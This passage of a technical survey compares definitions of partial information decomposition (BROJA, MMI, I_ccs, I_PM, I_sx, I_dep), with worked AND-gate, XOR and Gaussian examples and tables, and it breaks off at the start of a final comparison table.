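When the variables are Gaussian and the target is a single number, one source always ranks above the other. In *Partial Information Decomposition via Deficiency for Multivariate Gaussians*, Venkatesh and Schamberg (2021) identify this as the reason BROJA agrees with MMI. When the target is a vector, X1 ranks above X2 only if its signal-to-noise ratio is at least as high in every direction of the target.

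They compute a related measure that Banerjee and colleagues had proposed, which turns the Blackwell order into an amount. Add noise to X2 so that it imitates X1's channel as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch, averaged over the target, is the deficiency δ1, which is zero exactly when X2 ranks above X1. (The mismatch is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in bits of how far one distribution is from another.) With δ2 for the opposite comparison, redundancy is

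R = min{I(X1;Y) − δ1, I(X2;Y) − δ2}.

The definition takes the minimum because the two differences may not be equal. Finding the best noise is difficult, so Venkatesh and Schamberg allow only linear transformations with added Gaussian noise and simplify the search further. The imitation they find may be worse than the best one, so their method can overstate unique information and understate redundancy and synergy, but not the reverse.

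Tests on 80,000 randomly drawn Gaussian systems produced no negative atoms. Both sources had unique information in 93.6% of the 75,723 systems with a vector target. This suggests that the MMI formula, when applied to vector targets, will usually miss unique information that a definition based on the Blackwell order would find, although results for random systems may not carry over to trained networks.

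An exact formula for BROJA now exists for Gaussian vectors, which removes much of the practical reason for using the approximation. Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, choose axes for the target along which the uncertainty left by X1 and the uncertainty left by X2 both split into independent parts. Let λi be the variance that remains along axis i after seeing X2, divided by the variance that remains after seeing X1. Then

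U1 = ½ Σ max(0, log2 λi)

U2 = ½ Σ max(0, −log2 λi).

Each source has unique information along the axes on which it leaves less uncertainty. A single-number target has one axis, so only one source can have unique information, as Barrett found. For the previous section's target, (X1 + N1, X2 + N2), the two components have variances of 1 and 2 given X1, and 2 and 1 given X2. The variance ratios are therefore 2 and 1/2, and each source has 0.5 bits of unique information.

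### Correlation that the data lack

The solution for the AND gate looks odd because the inputs are independent, yet BROJA obtains their redundancy from a distribution in which they are always equal. A critic can fairly say that 0.311 bits is the redundancy of that distribution rather than of the AND gate.

Defenders can reply that Q is used to find how small the synergy could be given the pairs, not to describe the data. The real joint distribution still enters through I(X1,X2;Y). The conclusion that neither input has unique information also follows from the decision argument, which doesn't use Q. Someone who rejects the result therefore has to reject the fixed-pairs assumption or the use of decisions, not just the optimisation.

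A measure by Griffith and Ho, which Kolchinsky computes for the same gate, shows how much depends on the assumption. It also uses the most informative common part Q, but requires that, in the actual data, Q add no information about the target once either source is known. The best Q is then whether at least one input is 1, and redundancy drops to 0.123 bits. Kolchinsky does not consider the fixed-pairs assumption valid everywhere, and suggests that its validity may depend on the setting in which researchers use PID. Its clear advantage is that redundancy remains well defined when the two sources have never been observed together.

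For a network, the assumption affects what "redundant" means. Suppose the second input of the AND gate were a copy of the first, with each input's channel to the output unchanged. BROJA redundancy would still be 0.311 bits, but removing one input would lose no information about the output, whereas in the real gate it loses 0.5 bits. The difference appears in the synergy, which is 0 bits with the copied input and 0.5 bits in the real gate. High redundancy under BROJA therefore does not indicate that one component could replace another.

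### Whether one decision-maker is enough

Robin Ince, who introduced one of the pointwise definitions, objected in 2017 that a single person making a decision is too narrow a setting, and considered games between players who see different sources. In a game, the relation between the sources can matter. Suppose one player sees the first input of the AND gate and a rival sees the second. The inputs differ half of the time, and then the player who sees a 0 knows that the output is 0, while for the other player 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the sources were copies of each other, neither player would ever know more than the other. Single-person decision problems cannot distinguish the two cases, because each player can do equally well on average in both.

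One could answer that defining unique information through a game makes it depend on the relation between the sources, which BROJA deliberately assigns to synergy. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't show that a lone decision-maker is the right standard. The choice depends on whether unique information should mean that one source is more useful than the other on average, or that it sometimes provides information the other does not. The inputs of the AND gate have unique information only in the second sense.

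### More than two sources

BROJA gives a full non-negative decomposition only for two sources, as Rauh and colleagues' result implies, but parts of it extend to more. One can treat all the other sources as a single variable and calculate the unique information that source i has relative to them. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that adding sources to the comparison never increases this amount. The union information, and therefore the total synergy, also extends to any number of sources.

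*MaxEnt3D_Pid* (Makkeh, Chicharro and colleagues, 2019) provides software for an extension to three sources that allows negative atoms, so the finer parts can no longer always be interpreted as amounts of information. The software solves four minimisations, one over all three sources and one for each pair.

### Computing and approximating BROJA

For discrete variables the minimisation is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. It has at most |Y|(|X1| − 1)(|X2| − 1) free parameters, where |·| is the number of values a variable can take. That is 2 for three binary variables and 810 for three variables with ten values each. The problem can still be badly conditioned. Bertschinger and colleagues found that a general-purpose Mathematica routine sometimes missed the optimum even for three independent fair bits, because the function is almost flat in one direction. *Computing the Unique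 Information* (2017) offers a dedicated algorithm that alternates between two simpler minimisations. The software by Makkeh and colleagues returns, along with the atoms, a measure of how far each solution is from satisfying the optimality conditions. With these tools, numerical error is a minor concern on small discrete systems.

Activations in a neural network are continuous and have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If they are roughly Gaussian, the formula by Sheelo and colleagues is fast. It reduced one analysis of brain scans from a projected 21 days to 14.5 minutes, and in a benchmark it matched the older iterative methods to within 3 × 10^−11 bits. But it is exact only for the true covariances. If the target and each source have 1,000 dimensions, applying the formula without first simplifying the data requires more than 2,000 samples, and estimates from limited samples are still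 biased beyond that point. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) provides corrections based on resampling.

For non-Gaussian data, *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) uses a neural network to transform each variable reversibly so that the source-target pairs become approximately Gaussian. Reversible transformations don't change mutual information, so the error comes from how far the transformed pairs still are from Gaussian.

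Another method, BATCH, trains neural networks to represent Q itself and adjusts them to keep the pairs close to those in the data. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, apply it to 26 models that answer questions about images. The sources are the image and the text, and the target is the model's answer. BATCH needs a target with finitely many values, so they use multiple-choice questions. They average the internal vectors for each source into one, which can discard information. To find what the model would answer from one source alone, they replace the other with noise. If the model's total score for the options falls below a threshold, they treat its answer as a uniform guess.

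These choices add to the uncertainty that comes from the definition. The definition calls for a model's average response to an image over the texts that actually accompany it, and the model's response to the image paired with noise may differ from that average. Xiu and colleagues test other thresholds and other ways of summarising the vectors, but such checks cannot detect an error common to all the variants. If the search for Q keeps the pairs intact but stops before reaching the minimum, it overstates both unique atoms and understates redundancy and synergy, all by the same number of bits. If the search also changes the pairs, the error can go in either direction.

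## Pointwise definitions

The two inputs of the AND gate are equally useful on average, but for particular input values, one may provide information that the other does not. Pointwise definitions divide up the information separately for each combination of source and target values, then average the results.

### Information from a single observation

The pointwise mutual information between a source value x and a target value y is

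i(x;y) = log2[p(y|x)/p(y)].

Pointwise mutual information is positive if learning x raises the probability of the y that occurred, and negative if learning x lowers that probability. The calculation of I_min for the AND gate included both positive and negative values. When the output is 0, an input of 0 provides 0.415 bits and an input of 1 provides −0.585 bits.

Researchers call a negative value misinformation. It means that the observation lowered the probability of the output that occurred, not that the input is faulty. Someone who sees the 1 is right to think both outputs equally likely. Finn and Lizier (2018) point out in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* that no source value is misinformative on average over the outcomes of the target. The average over all combinations is the ordinary mutual information, which is never negative.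 I_min averages over each source's values before it compares the sources, so it never compares single observations.

Finn and Lizier use a small system to argue for comparing single observations. The target is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Each time, one source, chosen at random, equals the target, and the other is 0. A 0 doesn't change the odds of the target, so one source always provides the whole bit and the other provides nothing. Finn and Lizier conclude that there is no redundancy and that each source has 0.5 bits of unique information. But the two sources have identical channels, so I_min and BROJA give 0.5 bits of redundancy, 0.5 bits of synergy and no unique information. Two network components that take turns carrying a signal would form a system like this one. The three pointwise definitions below all agree with Finn and Lizier on this system, but they differ on most others.

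### Common change in surprisal

Ince (2016), in *Measuring multivariate redundant information with pointwise common change in surprisal*, starts from the local co-information,

c(x1,x2,y) = i(x1;y) + i(x2;y) − i(x1,x2;y).

If both sources make y less surprising, and their separate reductions add up to more than the joint reduction, the excess, c, is an overlap. In general, the meaning of c's sign depends on whether the sources and the pair are informative or misinformative about y. When all three are informative, a positive c means redundant information and a negative c means synergy. When all three are misinformative, the meanings reverse, so a negative c means redundant misinformation. When one source raises the probability of y and the other lowers it, they have no change in common.

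Ince therefore keeps c only where i(x1;y), i(x2;y), i(x1,x2;y) and c itself all have the same sign, and counts zero elsewhere:

I_ccs = Σ p̃(x1,x2,y) c(x1,x2,y), summed over the outcomes where the four signs agree.

Here p̃ is the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the data on every pair of variables, including the pair of sources. The local terms also come from p̃. BROJA matches only the source-target pairs. Ince also matches the pair of sources, on the argument that unique information can appear in two-player games.

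In Ince's example of such a game, the target and both sources are all 0 half the time. Otherwise the target is 1 and exactly one source is 1, with either source equally likely. Each player sees one source and guesses the target, and the first player may also set the stake. She doubles it whenever she sees a 1, because she then knows the target is 1, while her rival sees a 0 and guesses wrong. Her rival wins just as often, but for half the stake. BROJA classes the 0.311 bits that each source provides about the target as redundant, while I_ccs classes them as unique.

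I_ccs also gives a more natural account of contributions that add up. Let the target be the sum of two independent fair bits. When the bits match, each provides 1 bit of information and the pair provides 2, so there is no overlap. When they differ, neither provides any information alone but the pair provides 1 bit, which is synergy. On average, I_ccs therefore gives zero redundancy, 0.5 bits of unique information for each source and 0.5 bits of synergy. BROJA gives 0.5 bits of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information.

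For Gaussian variables, I_ccs depends on the correlation between the sources, but MMI does not. Ince considered two sources that each have a correlation of 0.5 with the target. Under I_ccs, each source's information about the target is entirely unique when the sources are negatively correlated, and becomes entirely redundant as their correlation grows strongly positive.

Finn and Lizier object that the local co-information is still redundancy minus synergy for a single outcome, so treating it as pure redundancy wherever the signs agree assumes no synergy for those outcomes. The rule also assigns no redundancy to outcomes with mixed signs, which are the hard cases.

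### Minima over specificity and ambiguity

Finn and Lizier avoid comparing signed quantities by splitting the pointwise information in two:

i(x;y) = h(x) − h(x|y), where h(x) = log2[1/p(x)] and h(x|y) = log2[1/p(x|y)].

They call h(x) the specificity. A rare source value rules out more possibilities, so it has more potential to inform. They call h(x|y) the ambiguity, which is large when x is an unusual value to see alongside y. Neither part can be negative. Their redundancy, which Liardi and colleagues label I_PM, takes the smaller specificity and the smaller ambiguity:

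I_PM = Σ p(x1,x2,y)[min{h(x1), h(x2)} − min{h(x1|y), h(x2|y)}].

The two minima can come from different sources. Taking minima brings back the objection to I_min that equal amounts of information need not have the same content. Finn and Lizier reply that pointwise information depends only on how much probability an observation rules out, not on which of the outcomes that didn't occur it rules out. They imagine two gamblers with different tips on a race between four horses equally likely to win. Each tip rules out two horses, so each gambler bets on the winner and one loser, and each doubles their money. They win the same amount even though they backed different losers, so Finn and Lizier regard them as having had the same information. One could object that the tips differ in content, because the gamblers could name the winner by comparing them. Finn and Lizier count that extra advantage as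 synergy.

### Shared exclusions

Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020), in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*, avoid minima altogether. They consider someone who knows only that at least one of the sources has its observed value. Let W be the statement "X1 = x1 or X2 = x2". Anyone who has seen either source can confirm W, and it rules out exactly the cases that both observations rule out. The redundancy is the information in W:

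i_sx = log2[p(y|W)/p(y)]

I_sx = Σ p(x1,x2,y) i_sx.

"sx" stands for shared exclusion. "And" joins the sources within a group, and "or" joins the groups. For example, the statement for {1}{23} is "X1 = x1, or both X2 = x2 and X3 = x3".

The AND gate has four equally likely outcomes:

- Inputs 0 and 0, output 0. W is "X1 = 0 or X2 = 0", which excludes only the case where both inputs are 1. The output is 0 in all the remaining cases, so its probability rises from 3/4 to 1, and i_sx = log2(4/3) = 0.415 bits.
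- Inputs 0 and 1, output 0. W is "X1 = 0 or X2 = 1", which excludes only inputs 1 and 0. The output is 0 in two of the three remaining cases. Its probability falls from 3/4 to 2/3, and i_sx = log2(8/9) = −0.170 bits.
- Inputs 1 and 0, output 0. By symmetry, i_sx is again −0.170 bits.
- Inputs 1 and 1, output 1. W is "X1 = 1 or X2 = 1", which excludes only the case where both are 0. The output is 1 in one of the three remaining cases, so its probability rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and i_sx = 0.415 bits.

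The average is I_sx = (0.415 − 0.170 − 0.170 + 0.415)/4 = 0.123 bits. The other atoms follow by subtraction, here with an extra decimal to avoid rounding errors:

U1 = U2 = 0.3113 − 0.1226 = 0.1887 bits

S = R − C = 0.1226 + 0.1887 = 0.3113 bits.

The next table compares the three measures outcome by outcome, in bits.

| Inputs | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
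| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| i(x1;y) | 0.415 | 0.415 | −0.585 | 1 | 0.311 |
| i(x2;y) | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0.415 | 1 | 0.311 |
| i(x1,x2;y) | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 2 | 0.811 |
| I_ccs | 0.415 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.104 |
| I_PM | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 1 | 0.561 |
| I_sx | 0.415 | −0.170 | −0.170 | 0.415 | 0.123 |

I_ccs counts only the first outcome. In the middle two the inputs have opposite signs, and in the last their separate contributions add up exactly, so nothing overlaps. The resulting atoms are:

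| Definition | Redundancy | Unique to each input | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_ccs | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| I_PM | 0.561 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| I_sx | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| I_min, MMI and BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

I_ccs and I_sx nearly agree and lie inside the admissible range. I_PM lies well above it because its redundancy exceeds the total information either input provides. When the output is 0 and one input is 1, that input has 1 bit more ambiguity than the other. This happens to each input a quarter of the time, which accounts for the −0.25 bits.

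If the second input were a copy of the first, with the same channels to the output, all three pointwise measures would give 0.311 bits. Redundancy would therefore rise under I_ccs and I_sx but fall under I_PM. BROJA gives 0.311 bits in both cases. Because copying the input lowers I_PM, a high I_PM value is not evidence that two components are interchangeable.

### An unreliable copy

For the AND gate, I_ccs and I_sx give different points within the admissible range, but a second example from Finn and Lizier shows that they can also fall outside it. The target is a fair bit, X1 always equals it, and X2 equals it three quarters of the time. X2 provides 0.189 bits by itself and adds nothing once X1 is known. The admissible range is therefore a single point, and every non-negative PID gives the atoms in the first row.

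| Definition | Redundancy | Unique to X1 | Unique to X2 | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-negative PID | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0 | 0 |
| I_ccs | 0.439 | 0.561 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| I_PM | 1 | 0 | −0.811 | 0.811 |
| I_sx | 0.557 | 0.443 | −0.367 | 0.367 |

The unique information of X2 and the synergy together equal the information X2 adds once X1 is known. Here X2 adds nothing, so the two must sum to zero, and a negative unique atom comes with positive synergy of equal magnitude.

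If X2 is right only half the time, it is an irrelevant coin flip. I_PM still gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, with −1 bit unique to the coin. I_sx gives 0.415 bits each of redundancy and synergy. Only I_ccs gives the expected answer, 1 bit unique to X1. Finn and Lizier concede that "synergy" would be a dubious name for I_PM's 1 bit of synergy, because X1 alone predicts the target perfectly, and prefer to call it complementary information. A researcher who used I_PM or I_sx to look for cooperating components could find synergy between a component that predicts the target perfectly and one that produces noise.

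### The dispute over negative atoms

Williams and Beer introduced PID partly because interaction information can be negative. They promised atoms that "are never negative and always support a clear interpretation". The pointwise definitions allow negative atoms, so their defenders have to show that the atoms still always have a clear interpretation.

Ince argues that there was never a good reason to expect non-negative atoms. Mutual information is an average of positive and negative terms, and Jensen's inequality guarantees that the full average is non-negative, but not that its parts are. Finn and Lizier make a similar point with gambling. A gambler who bets optimally on a tip gains in the long run at a rate equal to the mutual information, but can lose on any single race. In the unreliable copy example, they say, X2's errors are what set it apart from X1, so an atom for what is distinctive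 about X2 should reflect those errors, even though X2 does not provide negative information overall.

Finn and Lizier can also explain every negative atom, because they decompose specificity and ambiguity separately. Both decompositions have only non-negative atoms, and each final atom is a specificity atom minus the corresponding ambiguity atom. Makkeh and colleagues prove the same for I_sx, whose informative part is log2[1/p(W)] and whose misinformative part is log2[1/p(W|y)]. For the AND gate with inputs 0 and 1, these parts are 0.415 and 0.585 bits, and their difference is the −0.170 bits found above.

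Critics reply that an atom should be a share of a whole. Liardi and colleagues attribute the long-standing preference for non-negative atoms to their clear interpretation, for example as information transmitted. No system can transmit or store −0.25 bits. When one atom is negative, the others add up to more than the total. In the unreliable copy, I_PM gives a combined 1.811 bits of redundancy and synergy, although the sources provide only 1 bit. *Secret Sharing and Shared Information* (2017) questions whether "decomposition" is the right word for such a result, but does not claim that negative terms can never make sense. It also recommends avoiding the word "misinformation". A negative value would be easy to interpret if the source were wrong, but here it can come from an accurate observation followed by an unlikely outcome.

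XOR makes the defence harder. Suppose both inputs are 1, so the output is 0. Someone told only that at least one input is 1 has three cases left, and the output is 0 in only one of them. The probability of the true output falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so i_sx = log2[(1/3)/(1/2)] = −0.585 bits. The other outcomes give the same value by symmetry. I_sx therefore gives −0.585 bits of redundancy, 0.585 bits unique to each input and only 0.415 bits of synergy, although XOR is the standard example of pure synergy.

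Makkeh and colleagues accept this result and explain what the negative average means. They imagine a channel that sends true statements of the form "X1 = a or X2 = b", where either one or both halves may be true. For XOR there are twelve equally likely combinations of an outcome and a statement. The receiver predicts the output correctly in the eight where only one half is true, and wrongly in the four where both are. I_sx averages over only those four. The receiver must not know whether one or both halves are true, because knowing that both are would reveal both inputs. This gives the negative value a definite meaning, but the situation is artificial, and it is hard to see what it would correspond to inside a network.

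I_ccs has a different problem. Misinformation can't explain all its negative atoms. In another of Ince's examples, the sources are three independent fair bits, and the target records whether the first two differ and whether the last two differ. A single source provides no information about the target, each pair provides 1 bit, and all three together provide 2. Ince argues that the three pairs provide different information, so each gets an atom of 1 bit, and the atom for all three sources must be −1 for the total to be 2. No observation in this system lowers the probability of the target's actual value. Ince attributes the −1 to mechanistic redundancy between the pairs, but that does not explain how redundancy can appear as negative synergy.

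*Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) argues that anyone proposing a measure with negative atoms must show that those atoms can be interpreted. I_PM and I_sx meet that standard better than I_ccs, because the origin of each of their negative values is known. But knowing why an atom is negative doesn't make its size easy to use. Ince notes that a unique atom could be zero because redundant information and redundant misinformation cancel. Researchers turned to PID in part because co-information has the same weakness.

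### What the measures gain and lose

Unlike BROJA, all three measures extend to the full lattice for any number of sources, and I_PM and I_sx do so without optimisation. Makkeh and colleagues show that the time to compute one redundancy value of I_sx for a given outcome grows linearly with the size of the joint distribution, although using I_sx does not slow the growth in the number of atoms as sources are added.

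The values can be hard to interpret even when every atom has one. Ince added a third source to the AND gate, a copy of the first input. The redundant and unique atoms move to new places on the lattice and keep their values, as one would expect of all the original atoms. But the synergy spreads over several places, and atoms of 0.14 and −0.14 bits appear across the lattice. One of these is −0.14 bits unique to the first input, although that input now has an exact copy. When Makkeh and colleagues did the same with XOR, every atom of I_sx kept its value.

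I_sx is also differentiable wherever all probabilities are positive, because its formula has no minimum, maximum or sign test. Each atom therefore varies smoothly with the distribution, and researchers have since used gradient descent to train networks to increase or decrease a chosen atom. I_PM is continuous, but its minima make it not differentiable at some points. Ince conjectured that I_ccs is also continuous, but Liardi and colleagues list it as discontinuous.

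I_PM and I_sx are the only measures among the 19 that Liardi and colleagues compare to satisfy the target chain rule. For I_sx the proof takes one line. The statement W does not mention the target, so for a target with parts y1 and y2,

log2[p(y1,y2|W)/p(y1,y2)] = log2[p(y1|W)/p(y1)] + log2[p(y2|y1,W)/p(y2|y1)].

For I_PM, the ambiguity about the first part is also the specificity for the second part given the first, so the two cancel in the sum of the steps. The rule lets a researcher analyse a target piece by piece, in any order, and get the same total redundancy. It is incompatible with non-negative atoms, so these two measures could not have had both.

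All three measures also violate the first half of monotonicity, since the redundancy between two sources can exceed the information that one of them carries about the target. I_PM and I_sx violate the independent identity property too, so they assign nonzero redundancy to two independent bits when the target is a copy of both. I_ccs satisfies that property but not the chain rule.

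## The dependency-based definition

*Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield, 2017) introduced I_dep, a definition whose atoms are never negative. Its redundancy and unique information, as well as its synergy, can depend on how the sources relate to each other. In BROJA, which also has no negative atoms, only the synergy depends on that relation. I_ccs takes account of the relation too, but some of its atoms are negative.

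Like BROJA, I_dep starts from unique information, which James and colleagues attribute to the statistical link between a source and the target. They remove this link and calculate how much restoring it raises the information that both sources together provide about the target. The increase depends on which other links are present, so they try every combination and use the smallest increase. The link contributes at least this amount in every combination.

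### Maximum-entropy distributions

Removing a link requires a distribution that matches the data in some respects but not others. Suppose we want to keep the joint probabilities of X1 and Y and the individual probabilities of X2, and nothing else. Many distributions meet these constraints. James and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because it has no structure beyond what the constraints require. In this example, X2 is independent of X1 and Y in that distribution.

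If we also keep the joint probabilities of X2 and Y, the maximum-entropy distribution is

q(x1,x2,y) = p(y) p(x1|y) p(x2|y).

The sources are now independent once the target is known, so any relation between them comes from the target alone.

The distribution that keeps all three pairs has no general formula, but a simple procedure finds it. The procedure starts from a table of equal probabilities, rescales it to match the first pair, then the second, then the third, and repeats until all three match. Ince uses this distribution for I_ccs. The distribution can still differ from the data. In XOR, any two of the variables are independent, so keeping the three pairs gives three independent coin flips, in which the sources provide no information about the target.

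### The AND gate on the constraint lattice

Each of the three pairs can be kept or dropped, which gives eight sets of constraints, from none (all variables independent) to all three. The full distribution is a ninth node at the top. These nodes form a lattice, separate from the redundancy lattice of Williams and Beer, that is ordered by which constraints each node includes. Four steps in this new lattice add the link between X1 and Y. The table gives the joint information I(X1,X2;Y) in bits for the AND gate before and after each of these steps.

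| Links already present | Before | After adding X1–Y | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| X1–X2 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| X2–Y | 0.311 | 0.541 | 0.230 |
| X1–X2 and X2–Y | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, only X1 has a direct link to the output after the step, so the joint information is what X1 provides by itself.

In the third row, the inputs become independent given the output. When the output is 0, each input is 1 a third of the time, so both are 1 a ninth of the time. The probability of two 1s with an output of 0, which never occurs in the real gate, is therefore 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/12. Both inputs are 1 with total probability 1/12 + 1/4 = 1/3, and the output is then 1 three quarters of the time, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. For all other inputs, the output is certainly 0. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.811/3 = 0.270 bits, so the inputs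 provide 0.811 − 0.270 = 0.541 bits about the output.

In the last row, the three pairs together reproduce the real gate. The inputs are independent, so both are 1 a quarter of the time, and the cases with an output of 1 already account for that quarter.

The smallest increase is 0.230 bits, and by symmetry the second input has the same unique information. The other atoms follow by subtraction:

R = 0.3113 − 0.2296 = 0.0817 bits

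S = R − C = 0.0817 + 0.1887 = 0.2704 bits.

The step from the three pairs to the full distribution adds no link between a source and the target, so it never contributes to unique information. In XOR, the joint information is 0 at all eight lower nodes and rises to 1 bit only at this last step, so I_dep counts the whole bit as synergy.

### A formula with two comparison distributions

Van Santen and colleagues reduce the four steps to a short formula. The first two increases always equal I(X1;Y). The other two are values of the conditional mutual information I(X1;Y|X2), calculated in two different distributions. Call them Q_ind, in which the sources are independent given the target, and Q_pair, which keeps all three pairs. Then

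U1 = min{I(X1;Y), I_ind(X1;Y|X2), I_pair(X1;Y|X2)}.

Conditional mutual information equals I(X1;Y) minus co-information. Subtracting U1 from I(X1;Y) therefore gives the redundancy:

R = max{I_ind(X1;X2), C_pair}.

The first term is the co-information of Q_ind. It equals the information the two sources share under Q_ind, so it is never negative. It measures how much information the sources would share if the target were their only connection, and the redundancy under I_dep is at least this large. In the AND gate's Q_ind, the inputs match two thirds of the time, which gives 1 − 0.918 = 0.082 bits, as before. The formula is symmetric in the two sources, so starting from either one gives the same atoms.

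The unique atoms cannot be negative, because each is the smallest of several mutual informations. Synergy cannot be negative either. Distributions with the same three pairwise marginals have the same single-variable and pairwise entropies, so their co-informations differ only through their joint entropies. The distribution with the highest joint entropy therefore has the highest co-information, so C_pair is at least C, and R is also at least C.

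Either term used alone can make part of the decomposition negative. The dit library includes a restricted form of I_dep that uses only C_pair, and its redundancy for the AND gate is −0.189 bits. Lyu, Clark and Raviv proposed using only the other term. Van Santen and colleagues test it on two identical sources that match a fair target bit 90% of the time. All 0.531 bits that the sources carry about the target are redundant, but the term gives only 0.320 bits of redundancy, which makes synergy −0.211 bits.

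### The difference from BROJA

BROJA minimises the same conditional mutual information, but over every distribution that keeps the original source-target marginals. That set includes Q_ind and Q_pair, so BROJA's minimum is never higher than I_dep's. I_dep therefore never gives less unique information than BROJA, or more redundancy or synergy, as Van Santen and colleagues show. For the AND gate, I_dep uses only two values for the probability of the impossible combination, 0 and 1/12, while BROJA can raise that probability to 1/4.

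If the second input were a copy of the first, with the same channels to the output, BROJA's redundancy would not change. Under I_dep, redundancy would rise from 0.082 to 0.311 bits, because C_pair would reflect that the inputs are identical. This sensitivity means that I_dep, unlike BROJA, needs data in which both sources appear together.

Advocates of I_dep object that BROJA finds no unique information in the system from Ince's betting game. In this system, which they call "reduced or", the two sources are never both 1. According to dit's documentation, they object because a source that shows a 1 has information about the target that the other source lacks at that moment. Under I_dep, 0.238 of the 0.311 bits that each source has about the target are unique.

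James and colleagues also prove that I_dep satisfies the Williams and Beer axioms and the identity property. The identity property follows from the formula. If the target is a copy of both sources, it determines them both, so Q_ind is the data distribution and the redundancy is I(X1;X2).

### Gaussian variables

Kay and Ince (2018), in *Exact Partial Information Decompositions for Gaussian Systems Based on Dependency Constraints*, worked out I_dep for Gaussian data. Correlations describe such data completely, so keeping all three pairs returns the original distribution, and C_pair is simply C. In Q_ind, the correlation between the sources is the product of their correlations with the target, r1 and r2. If the target is a single number,

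R = max{C, −½ log2(1 − r1²r2²)}.

In the earlier example, Y = X1 + X2 + N, the sources and noise are independent and each have variance 1. Each source accounts for a third of the target's variance, so r1² = r2² = 1/3. The second term is ½ log2(9/8) = 0.085 bits, and C is negative, so redundancy is 0.085 bits. The table adds I_dep to the earlier comparison, in bits.

| | Redundancy | Unique to each source | Synergy |
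|---|---|---|---|
| MMI, I_min and BROJA | 0.292 | 0 | 0.5 |
| I_dep | 0.085 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| Bottom of the range | 0 | 0.292 | 0.208 |

About half of the information is now unique, which is closer to how someone who knew the mechanism would describe it. The gap can't close completely, because I_dep assigns some redundancy to any two independent sources that both correlate with a single Gaussian target. That redundancy is at most 0.208 bits, compared with 0.5 for MMI, because the squared correlations of independent sources with the target can't add up to more than 1.

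Kay and Ince prefer I_dep to MMI because under MMI two sources can never both have unique information. They find this hard to accept for noisy sums, where two independent sources should each improve an estimate of the target. In one example, the sources have correlations of 0.7 and −0.7 with the target and −0.2 with each other. I_dep assigns each source 0.288 bits of unique information, while MMI assigns zero to both. Kay and Ince drew 50 samples from this system and tested whether a model without one of the source-target links could fit them. No such model fit, which they took as support for I_dep's large unique atoms. But the test can't settle the matter, because it detects only that a source adds information once the other is known. This added information is the sum of unique information and synergy, and under MMI it is all synergy.

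The choice of definition matters less when one source is nearly redundant. Kay and Ince predicted the grip strength of 84 male students from the circumferences of their biceps and forearms. Bicep size adds almost no information about grip strength beyond what forearm size provides, and no atom differs by more than 0.005 bits between I_dep and MMI.

### Switching between two regimes

For Gaussian data with a single-number target, redundancy under I_dep depends on the correlation between the sources only above a threshold. Suppose both sources have a correlation of 0.5 with the target. While the correlation between the sources is below 0.25, redundancy stays at 0.047 bits and only synergy changes, as it would under MMI. Synergy falls to zero at 0.25 and stays there, which Kay and Ince describe as synergy switching off. Above 0.25, redundancy grows and the unique atoms shrink, until all the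 information is redundant when the sources are identical. The atoms change abruptly in slope at 0.25, so I_dep is not differentiable there.

Redundancy under I_dep does not always grow as the sources become more correlated, although Kay and Ince think it natural that it should. Van Santen and colleagues consider sources whose correlations with the target are 0.6 and 0.4. Redundancy stays at 0.043 bits until the correlation between the sources reaches 0.24. It then rises to 0.126 bits at a correlation of 0.67, where the weaker source is just a noisy version of the stronger one, but falls back to 0.043 bits by about 0.88. At that point the sources are very similar but differ in how they relate to the target, so the small difference between them is informative. Low redundancy under I_dep therefore does not prove that two network components have dissimilar activity.

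Kay and Ince also extend the formula to sources and targets with several dimensions, using correlation matrices. When the two contributions in the example above are separate components of the target, (X1 + N1, X2 + N2), the sources are already independent given the target, so Q_ind is the data distribution. I_dep then gives no redundancy or synergy and 0.5 bits of unique information for each source, in agreement with BROJA. On measurements from 73 women, with the calcium content of two bones as the target, I_dep assigns 0.08 bits of unique information to a pair of bone diameters relative to age, weight and height, while MMI assigns none.

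### Objections and limits

The objection that BROJA computes redundancy from a distribution other than the data's also applies to I_dep, to a lesser degree. In the additive Gaussian example, the sources are independent, but the 0.085 bits of redundancy come from a distribution in which their correlation is 1/3. Van Santen and colleagues therefore treat such values as statements about the data relative to the chosen comparison distributions. A different choice would be equally legitimate mathematically, and we cannot tell from the data which is right.

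Decision problems provide a justification for BROJA's choice, but I_dep has no comparable justification. The two inputs of the AND gate are equally useful in every decision about the output, yet I_dep gives each 0.230 bits of unique information. Ince's game shows that such information can matter when players compete, but no known game yields the value of 0.230 bits. James and colleagues acknowledge that their measure lacks a clear operational meaning, that is, a task in which its value is the amount gained or lost.

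I_dep also gives a complete decomposition only for two sources, as Kay and Ince note. With three sources, determining the atoms takes 11 more equations than Shannon's quantities provide, and knowing the unique information of every source would only reduce that shortfall to 8. To study more than two network components with I_dep, a researcher has to analyse them in pairs or merge them into two groups, and merging hides any redundancy or synergy inside each group.

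## Small systems on which the definitions give different answers

Four small systems distinguish most of the definitions. In each system, the two sources have the same relation to the target, so their unique information is equal and three numbers describe the whole decomposition. Each entry in the table gives redundancy, the unique information of each source, and synergy, in bits.

| Definition | Two-bit copy | SUM | Pointwise-unique | Shared bit plus XOR |
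|---|---|---|---|---|
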